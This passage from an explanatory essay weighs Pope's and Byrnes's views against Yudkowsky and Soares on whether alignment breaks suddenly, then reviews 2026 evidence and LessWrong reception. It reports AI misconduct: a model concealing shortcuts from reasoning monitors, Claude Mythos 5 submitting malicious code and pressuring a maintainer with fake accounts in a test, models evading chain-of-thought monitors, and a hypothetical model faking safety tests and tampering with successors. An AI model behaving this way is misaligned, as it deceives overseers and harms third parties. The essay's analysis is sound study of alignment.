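A simple sum shows why AI research by AIs might speed things up less suddenly than culture did. If *H* is what human researchers add to progress each month and *A* is what AIs add, then:

progress per month = *H* + *A*

When *A* catches up with *H*, research moves twice as fast as it would with people alone. If *A* then doubled every six months, two years later research would move 17 times as fast as with people alone. Pope estimated a factor of about 100,000 for culture.

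That standard is very generous, though. At 17 times normal speed, a year would contain 17 years of AI research, and people would have to notice and fix problems at the same pace. Practising beforehand also helps only with problems that existing systems already have. The staff at Soares's imaginary company ran plenty of experiments before the turn, and all of them went well.

### Eight techniques and eleven advances

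Pope defended his expectation about alignment by listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances. He didn't expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance.

The techniques included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers using written principles and then learns from the revisions. The advances included the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, and RETRO, which lets a model look up passages in a database. Pope expected RLHF methods developed under older scaling laws to work on models built with the Chinchilla ones. He expected more trouble from switching to RETRO, because engineers might have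 to readjust the RLHF settings and anyone analysing the model would have an extra part to keep track of. He thought ordinary engineering could deal with this, especially since the researchers behind these advances hadn't even been trying to keep them compatible with alignment techniques.

Pope made an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Researchers who study how networks compute their answers need different tools for different designs, which was one reason he was more sceptical of that approach to alignment.

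These results were Pope's predictions. He thought it was very important to measure the interference, and suggested that researchers start right away by picking a technique and an advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

But most of the eleven advances make training cheaper, larger or more stable. Using 8-bit arithmetic, for example, doesn't give a model a new reason to deceive anyone. Soares expected alignment to fail when an AI became able to understand its situation and act on it, and developers could apply all eleven advances to a model without bringing it close to that ability.

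Eleven advances is also a small sample. If one advance in ten made existing alignment techniques useless, the chance that eleven in a row would be harmless would be 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Counting 88 pairs doesn't help much, because an advance that made models deceptive would probably defeat several techniques at once. Pope could fairly reply that nobody can test an advance that the people predicting it haven't described.

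In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa report an example of interference from Google's own training, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model discussed 61% fewer shortcuts openly, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. This wasn't one of Pope's pairs, but it fits his view that such problems are fixable, because engineers can avoid it by leaving the reasoning alone. It also shows that a small change in training can weaken a safety technique while appearing to help.

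### When an AI chooses its own lessons

Pope was more worried about AIs that refine their own training data. He had argued, against Yudkowsky's picture of mind space, that a model gets its values mostly from its data, so an AI that keeps changing its own data could drift away from human values.

Pope still thought the risk was manageable. He argued that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Language models also learn from a huge variety of internet text, and if many parts of it could ruin their alignment, today's techniques would already be failing. He was less confident about what would happen over several rounds of models learning from earlier models' output. He also expected an AI to need new experiments to become competent in a new field, much as scientific theories stall without new data.

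The point about internet text is less reassuring than it seems, because developers choose that text without the model's input, while an AI that selects its own data would do so based on whatever values it already had. A slight bias could then grow with each round of data selection.

### Byrnes's replacement for evolution

Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry in his 2025 review of the dispute. He agreed that evolution was not a great analogy for AI training. He instead imagined a designer called Ev, who writes the human genome as a programmer writes training code and then leaves people to learn on their own. The genome in this story corresponds to code rather than to a trained network's weights, and Pope had drawn a similar comparison.

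Byrnes focused on the last 100,000 years, in which humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without anyone giving them better training data. Language models have also improved quickly, but only because people kept supplying more layers, more data and better training methods.

Byrnes thought that human-like learning requires a way to generate ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to accumulate them without limit. Selection is easy in Go, where the rules determine who won. In most fields, people rely on discernment, a general ability to tell whether ideas are coherent. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field remove mistakes from the next edition of the textbook.

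The effect of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a learner's checks accept good ideas with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. After *k* independent checks:

odds that an accepted idea is good = original odds × (*a*/*b*)ᵏ

If 10% of new ideas are good, *a* is 90% and *b* is 5%, then one check raises the share of good ideas to 67% and a second raises it to 97%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the share stays at 10%, however many ideas the learner collects.

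In January 2025, Byrnes didn't think any publicly available model had all three abilities to a significant degree. Lasting changes to a model came only from training, which still depended heavily on existing human knowledge. He used "sharp left turn" to mean the change from this situation to open-ended autonomous learning, which he said hadn't started.

Byrnes also distinguished his scenario from AIs doing AI research. If AIs improved their successors in the ways human researchers do now, that would be like early humans breeding more intelligent children. Our ancestors instead learned more with the brains they had. His scenario therefore has more in common with Pope's AI that seeks its own data, and with the argument over continual learning.

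The turn Byrnes described need not be very sharp. It might come from a new algorithm or from a smaller change in how developers set up training. He would bet on it taking longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he cynically expected people to waste that time.

*A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* cites Byrnes's review as a reason to think that the analogy with evolution still has some merit. But Byrnes uses human history only to show that open-ended learning is possible. This requires a much weaker analogy, since people invented science without outside help whether or not natural selection resembles gradient descent.

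### Does ability or alignment generalise further?

A reviewer on the AI Alignment Forum complained that many people in the field had read Soares's post but completely missed the part about why alignment would break. The reviewer understood the sharp left turn as a claim about particular dynamics, rather than the observation that abilities have sometimes generalised better than good behaviour.

The dynamics don't have to involve evolution. One can use Byrnes's idea of selection to restate Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the world corrects beliefs but not goals. True beliefs pass tests against reality more often than false ones (*a* is larger than *b*), so knowledge improves. An AI with bad goals can build a bridge as well as one with good goals, so both pass equally often, and the odds of good goals stay where they started. So as an AI learns by itself in new fields, its abilities are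 steadily corrected but its goals aren't.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. In his view, it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. People also write about their values constantly, so a model can learn a lot about them from ordinary text. Learning to act competently over long periods in a complicated world is much harder. On this view, an AI would understand what people want well before it could overpower them.

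Burget, who discussed the review with Byrnes in its comments, thought it was hard to exaggerate how much more detail developers can give an AI about what they want than Ev gave humans. Burget said that language models have learned from millions of anecdotes and people's reactions to them, from judges' rulings and from thousands of philosophy books. Ev gave humans only some crude and inconsistent desires for things such as food and comfort.

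Byrnes accepted that developers can hope to do better than Ev. He also thought Millidge's side was partly right, because an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful can apply that motivation in many unfamiliar situations. But he doubted that the motivation would stay robust in an AI that kept generating, testing and accumulating ideas, because that process would repeatedly change its concepts and options.

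He reconciled the two positions partly by pointing out that they assume different amounts of autonomy. If people supervise the learning, they can check how an AI is changing and correct it, so its good motives only have to generalise a little between checks. If the AI learns by itself, mistakes can build on one another. For example, if each round of learning has a 99% chance of leaving an AI's goals intact, the chance that they are still intact after 100 unsupervised rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If supervisors catch and repair nine failures out of ten, the chance for each round rises to 99.9%, and the chance after 100 rounds is about 90%.

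The 99% is invented, and Pope would probably put it higher. But the example shows how Millidge could be right about a closely supervised assistant while Soares was right about an autonomous researcher. It also isn't enough for developers to know how to supervise an AI, because supervision is slow and a company that does less of it may get more work done, at least for a while. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic, though he suggested some approaches that might work.

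Burget also expected abilities to grow gradually. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the accuracy required. By that rule, a model 10% more accurate takes almost seven times the compute (1.1²⁰), and one twice as accurate takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). If each new model is only slightly better than the last, techniques that worked on one should usually work on the next. Burget made an exception for AIs improving themselves without human involvement, a practice he wanted governments to ban.

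Byrnes answered that scaling was irrelevant, since humans had made their progress without any increase in the brain's computing power. Burget then said he understood the change Byrnes was worried about, found it scary too, and didn't think they disagreed very much.

Byrnes added that observing today's models can't settle whether alignment would survive autonomous learning, because the turn hasn't happened. This makes his argument hard to refute, which is a reason to be somewhat wary of it. He did at least name a sign to watch for, an AI that permanently corrects its own mistakes in fields such as economics and philosophy, where no program can check the answer.

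### *AGI Ruin* after four years

In April 2026 the LessWrong user lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, reassessed the 43 items of *AGI Ruin*. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc still agreed with most of them but came away with a distinctly more negative impression of Yudkowsky's perspective. Six of lc's verdicts are relevant to the sharp left turn.

| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | lc's verdict |
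|---|---|---|
| 8 | Skill at the problems we want AI to solve readily carries over to those we don't | Wrong in the way that matters |
| 12 | A highly intelligent system faces very different conditions from a less intelligent one | Weakly true, but used to support a false conclusion |
| 15 | Fast gains in ability may break many alignment assumptions at once | No such gains yet |
| 16 | Training on a target doesn't make a system want that target | True, but language models don't seem to pursue any loss function |
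| 21 | Capabilities generalise further than alignment once they generalise far | Agrees |
| 23 | Useful AIs will tend to resist correction | Current agents accept changed instructions |

The verdict on item 8 supports Pope's expectation that abilities would spread less widely. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training tasks for particular skills, and lc argued that a model improves much faster at the skill it is trained on than at anything else. If training on mathematics also taught law and programming, companies could avoid most of that spending.

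Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He granted that specialised training can push a model slightly ahead in one field, but thought the only way to go much further was to make it better at everything. He said that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers. He thought a company that trained only on mathematics would soon stop making progress even there, because the model would learn the peculiarities of its exercises. Another commenter had thought the first reasoning models might generalise broadly. When they didn't, the commenter moved slightly towards thinking that powerful AI was further away.

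The two sides may be comparing different things. Habryka suggested that models of the same generation differ according to what their developers trained them on, while a new generation tends to be better at many tasks at once. If so, abilities do spread, but not as suddenly as Soares described. AI companies have data that would show how much training in one skill improves others, but they seldom publish it.

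lc accepted item 21, the source of the sharp left turn, and objected mainly to timing. In lc's view, Yudkowsky relies on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful that is, so readers can't tell from his warnings how much useful and safe work AIs could do first. The same complaint applies to Soares's sharp left turn, for which he gives no date or level of ability.

Critics in the comments thought lc was judging future systems by present ones. One expected AIs to resist correction more as they became more coherent. Another thought a very capable AI's plans could take people months or years to understand, which would make supervision much harder.

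People also disagreed about whether AIs doing AI research would advance alignment as much as capability. One commenter had seen stronger published results from automated safety research than from automated capability research, and thought this was because safety experiments need less compute, so an AI can try more of them. Habryka replied that those results weren't the kind of work that aligning a superintelligence requires. If he is right, Pope's research loop could speed up capability more than alignment.

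### Evidence on pace

Before releasing a new flagship model in October 2026, Google DeepMind looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), contrasts that finding with Google co-founder Sergey Brin's statement that Gemini models were starting to improve themselves.

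By then AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. Agents handled 11.9% by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

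These figures fit together better than they might seem to. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and gives no help with the rest, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 11.9%, the factor is only 1.14. The real factor could be higher, because AI also helps with changes that people finish, or lower, because writing code is only part of research. DeepMind's staff still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

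So the loop was running by late 2026 without transforming the pace of progress. This doesn't rule out the upward bend Pope described, since he expected it around the time AIs contributed more than people, and people were still doing the most important parts of the work. Also, part of the evidence was a survey of only 12 senior staff.

A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of development. He gave no measurements, and he had an interest in promoting his company. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that much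 of the improvement came from decisions made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no big, sudden change.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the AI industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. He also said that everyone was short of compute, because the supply in 2026 depended on decisions from 2024. That kind of shortage slows self-improvement, since an AI still has to wait for chips to test its ideas. But specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it down.

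Steady progress in ability doesn't guarantee a steady increase in danger, however. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared the danger to a function that stays at zero until its input becomes positive:

danger = max(0, *x*)

If *x* starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, nothing happens for more than four years, and then the danger appears without any change in the rate of progress. In the commenter's story, one model seems harmless, and a slightly better one fakes its safety tests and tampers with the training of its successors. This version drops the claim that abilities will jump, but keeps the most important part of the sharp left turn, that alignment fails when people don't expect it.

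### Evidence on whether good behaviour carries over

Three months after lc wrote that current agents rarely showed the expected failures in practice, a serious incident occurred during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. The institute said that no harm resulted.

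The institute then replayed the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. But when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

That is a difficulty for Millidge's argument that alignment generalises further because values are easy to learn. The model could judge the action correctly and took it anyway. The argument explains why an AI would have good judgement, but the AI's choices also have to depend on that judgement, and here they didn't depend on it enough.

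The incident is much weaker evidence for a sharp left turn. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 had just made a sudden leap in ability, and a test of what a model can do with its safeguards off doesn't show how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The institute also noticed the attack and studied it, as people who believe in gradual correction would hope.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which looks like that kind of correction, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they became better behaved or better at recognising tests.

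Google's evidence is similarly mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thought the model seemed relatively well aligned by everyday measures. It made fewer things up than its predecessors and was extremely good at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. It was also much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and how this affected the results is unclear. People could normally read its reasoning. Argon could often evade monitors of that reasoning when it had an incentive to, but doing so made it worse at hard problems. That gives supervisors an advantage on the tasks where they need it most, but only as long as difficult work requires a model to think in words that people can read.

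## How did votes, reviews and a prize judge the two posts?

Readers thought well of Pope's two 2023 posts, though neither became one of LessWrong's favourites. The reply to the podcast got far more attention, while the evolution essay won $50,000. Neither the attention nor the prize is much evidence of whether people agreed with him.

### Karma and comments

The objections post had 230 comments on LessWrong by January 2025. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 21 comments and 166 karma, almost four times the evolution essay's 43 karma on that forum.

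The copy of Pope's essay on Open Philanthropy's site shows 149 LessWrong karma, and a LessWrong listing saved in July 2026 shows 214. Karma mostly rises over time, because people who find an old post and like it add to its score, while people who have changed their minds seldom withdraw a vote. The increase therefore doesn't mean that opinion of the essay improved.

Because established users' votes count for more, a score of 149 could come from 149 new users who all approved, or from about 25 established users whose votes count for six each. It could also be 200 points in favour and 51 against. The score also doesn't show what people liked. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, but a post gets only one score. One commenter on the objections post disagreed with much of it but was happy to see such a thorough reply. Another endorsed all of it, and held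 some of the objections more strongly than Pope did. If both upvoted the post, its karma doesn't show that difference.

Criticism of Yudkowsky can score very highly on LessWrong, the site he founded. A user pointed out in 2023 that Holden Karnofsky's critique of MIRI had been the site's top-scoring post for most of its history. *AGI Ruin* eventually overtook it, and less than a month later Paul Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* took first place. Pope's essay never came close to those scores.

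### Why did the podcast reply get so many more comments?

Pope was frustrated that his 2022 post on evolution had drawn less than 5% as many comments in seven months as his podcast reply drew in a day. The reply had 230 comments after almost two years, so the 2022 post can't have had more than about 11 in those seven months. Yet the 2022 post made much the same argument, and it responded to Yudkowsky's careful writing rather than his off-the-cuff remarks.

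A member of the LessWrong team told Pope that people enjoy discussing the flaws in a popular, unrehearsed presentation. The team member thought most comments on the site come from self-perpetuating arguments between people who are slightly annoyed and misunderstand one another.

That may explain some of the difference, but the size of the podcast's audience probably mattered too. People are more likely to care about a rebuttal if they have already heard the claim, and far more people had heard Yudkowsky on Bankless than had read item 16 of *AGI Ruin*. The podcast reply also covered so many subjects that almost any reader could find one to argue about. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum summarised it in 15 numbered points. Then Yudkowsky commented on the post, which set off a long argument about his manners.

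The same thing had happened to another of his critics. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the writer explains that they had made some notes on Yudkowsky's track record but left them alone until his "Death with Dignity" post, which treats humanity's death as almost certain. They then decided to publish because they thought the post was getting more attention than it should.

The number of comments is a poor measure of a post's quality. Some of the longest exchanges under the podcast reply were about remarks Pope had misread, and a more accurate post would have had fewer of them. But those exchanges also corrected him. The 2022 post had so few comments that it got much less such checking, even though Pope considered its argument more important.

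### The Open Philanthropy prize

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, opened a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 entries and gave prizes to six. Pope's evolution essay shared first place with one by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets don't expect such AI within 30 years. The two essays won $50,000 each, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) gives the total for all six as $225,000.

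David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Pope had recommended Wheaton's essay in a footnote to his objections.

Schukraft didn't say in the announcement why the judges had chosen any particular essay. The judges often found some of an essay's arguments much more convincing than others. They sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected, since a clear argument is easier for others to answer. Schukraft also thought a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

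Pope may therefore have won because the judges believed him, or because he argued unusually well for a view they doubted. The purpose of the contest makes it even harder to tell. Open Philanthropy was already worried about AI and had asked for challenges to its views, so it was always likely to reward people who were less worried. The prize is good evidence that the judges considered Pope's essay one of the best challenges they received. Outside the contest, though, they gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called its results the best recent challenge to their views on AI.

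Some people still took the prizes as a sign of what Open Philanthropy believed. One was upset that it seemed to be growing less worried just when the problem had become most urgent. When someone asked how much the contest had changed its views, Schukraft replied that the staff held a range of opinions and that the winning entries together hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader noted that the original announcement had listed ways an essay could be useful, such as changing a judge's best estimate, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, and asked whether any entry had done so. We would have learned more about Pope's essay from an answer than we do from its ranking.

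The prize seems to have affected Pope's critics more than the judges. One commenter worried that all the work by authors and judges would be wasted because nobody knew which arguments the judges had liked. They set up six prediction markets, one for each winning entry, on whether reviewing it would be a good use of time.

That autumn, about half a year after the essay appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit each published a full-length reply to it. Kulveit had already made some of his objections in a comment under the essay, but the prize gave critics a reason to write at length, since a winning essay might influence one of the largest funders of AI safety research. By the time Kulveit's reply came out, Pope no longer wanted to spend time defending the essay. He had revised the podcast post several times while its comments were coming in, and he might have done the same for the essay if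 the long replies had arrived in April.

### The 2023 Annual Review

LessWrong users judged the posts again in the Annual Review of 2023, which began at the end of 2024. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needed two positive votes to reach the discussion stage and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Anyone could write a review, but only people who opened an account before January 2023 could vote, so those who joined the site because of the Bankless episode could not.

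The final stage used quadratic voting, in which the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength. A voter with 100 points could use them all to give one post a vote of strength 10, or to give 25 posts a vote of strength 2 each.

The site then multiplied each vote by a number that depends on the voter's karma:

score = sum over all voters of (vote × voter's multiplier)

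*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that users quickly reach a multiplier of about 6, most longtime users have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. Each further point takes about twice as much karma as the one before, so a user with 14 has very roughly 256 (2⁸) times the karma of a user with 6, but only a little over twice the influence. This limits the power of the best-known users but still favours people whose writing the site already likes.

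LessWrong's users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, and 408 people voted. The results came out in February 2025. The full ranking numbers its 214 posts from zero, so the places below are one higher than the printed numbers. Besides Pope's posts and the replies to him, the table includes Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development and his short post on what predicting text requires, both from spring 2023. It also includes Yudkowsky's debate with Scott Alexander, a dialogue by Zack Davis between an optimist and a pessimist about language models, and Matthew Barnett's criticism of MIRI's older arguments about human values.

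| Post | Place |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown | 6th |
| Davis's dialogue | 15th |
| Yudkowsky on predicting text | 36th |
| Byrnes's reply to Pope and Belrose | 55th |
| Barnett on MIRI's older arguments | 63rd |
| Pope's objections to the podcast | 87th |
| Pope's evolution essay | 127th |
| Alexander and Yudkowsky's debate | 142nd |
| Kulveit's reply on culture | 179th |

The site features the top 50 posts. A commenter had asked in 2023 whether the objections post would be among them, and it wasn't. It finished in the top 1.4% of everything posted on LessWrong that year, and the essay finished in about the top 2%, but many of the posts they beat were never serious candidates. Among the 214 posts that reached the ranking, the objections post came somewhat above the middle and the essay somewhat below it.

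Loyalty to Yudkowsky can't fully explain these results. His debate with Alexander finished below both of Pope's posts, and Barnett's criticism finished above them. A critic also did well in the previous year's Review. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed the leaders among 339 nominated posts. Two posts from Yudkowsky's side came first, but Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* was fourth.

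Voters also didn't consistently prefer Pope's critics to Pope. They ranked Byrnes's reply to the later essay by Pope and Belrose well above both of Pope's posts, but ranked Kulveit's reply 52 places below the essay it answered. Mowshowitz's reply didn't make the list.

The ranking doesn't show why voters placed Pope's posts where they did. They may have found mistakes in the posts. But they were choosing posts of lasting value, so they could also have agreed with Pope and still ranked his posts below an essay on a more permanent subject. A point-by-point answer to a podcast tends to become less interesting once people forget the podcast, even if every point is right.

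### Who changed their mind?

The written reviews are more informative because they give reasons. One reviewer said the evolution essay had made them stop using the standard evolution analogies to think about alignment. They now thought instead about how evolution built the human reward system and how people come to value things their genes don't specify, which was almost exactly the change Pope had wanted.

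Even this reviewer wasn't entirely convinced. Gradient descent gives an AI far more feedback than natural selection gave the human reward system, and the reviewer kept changing their mind about whether that made AI safer. They also thought the genome might encode some fairly high-level concepts, such as "snake", which would mean evolution influenced human thought slightly more directly than Pope allowed. The example doesn't weaken his main point much, because our ancestors encountered snakes but had no concept of genetic fitness.

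A reviewer of the objections post wrote that it had strongly lowered his estimate of the chance of doom. This is a bigger claim than saying the post led him to reject one argument for doom, since a person can reject an argument and still believe its conclusion.

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of Yudkowsky's ice cream analogy conceded a factual error in it but became no less worried about AI. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that nothing in our ancestors' environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A reader replied that this was false, because people could have poured honey over animal fat. An equal mixture of honey and fat would be 41% sugar and 50% fat, while ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. A mixture with more fat and less honey would also have more salt than ice cream. The defender thought the analogy survived and was, if anything,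 more meaningful, because people turned out to prefer something cold, with less sugar and fat than they could have had, and hardly anyone could have predicted that.

Pope also changed how optimistic some people thought an informed person could be about AI. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown, a user called Raemon wrote that the most optimistic people who seemed to understand the core arguments put the risk of extinction this century at about 10%. Someone pointed out that Pope's estimate was 5%. Raemon hadn't read Pope's objections in full, but expected to lower the 10% figure to 5% after doing so. Raemon's own estimate of the risk stayed above 50%.

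Some of the praise came from people who already agreed with Pope. Another participant in that discussion called his post the best recent critique of MIRI's position from a deep learning perspective. This person already put the chance of doom at around 5% and thought LessWrong gave MIRI's old arguments about 100 times too much weight.

Reports like these are also a biased sample, because people who changed their minds have more reason to write about it. The reviews therefore show that Pope persuaded some people, but not how many. Suppose 1,000 people read a post and 50 change their minds. If one in ten of those 50 says so, and one in 200 of the other 950 says they were unmoved, there will be about five reports of each kind. Half of the reports would then describe a change of mind, although only 5% of readers changed their minds.

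There is little sign of a clear shift in the posts' standing. The podcast reply had more comments than the essay in 2023 and was still ahead of it in the Review two years later. Only the prize favoured the essay, and contest judges can consider only what people enter. The essay has gained karma since then, as old posts usually do. People were still arguing with it long after the prize, which is better evidence that it lasted. Steven Byrnes wrote his long reassessment of the sharp left turn during the Review, and the organisers singled it out for thanks when they announced the results.

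Nobody can tell whether Pope changed what the community believes without estimates from the same readers, including those who never comment, before and after they read him. Even with those estimates, his influence would have been hard to separate from other causes, because GPT-4 came out a week before the podcast reply and many people were revising their opinions of AI that spring for unrelated reasons.
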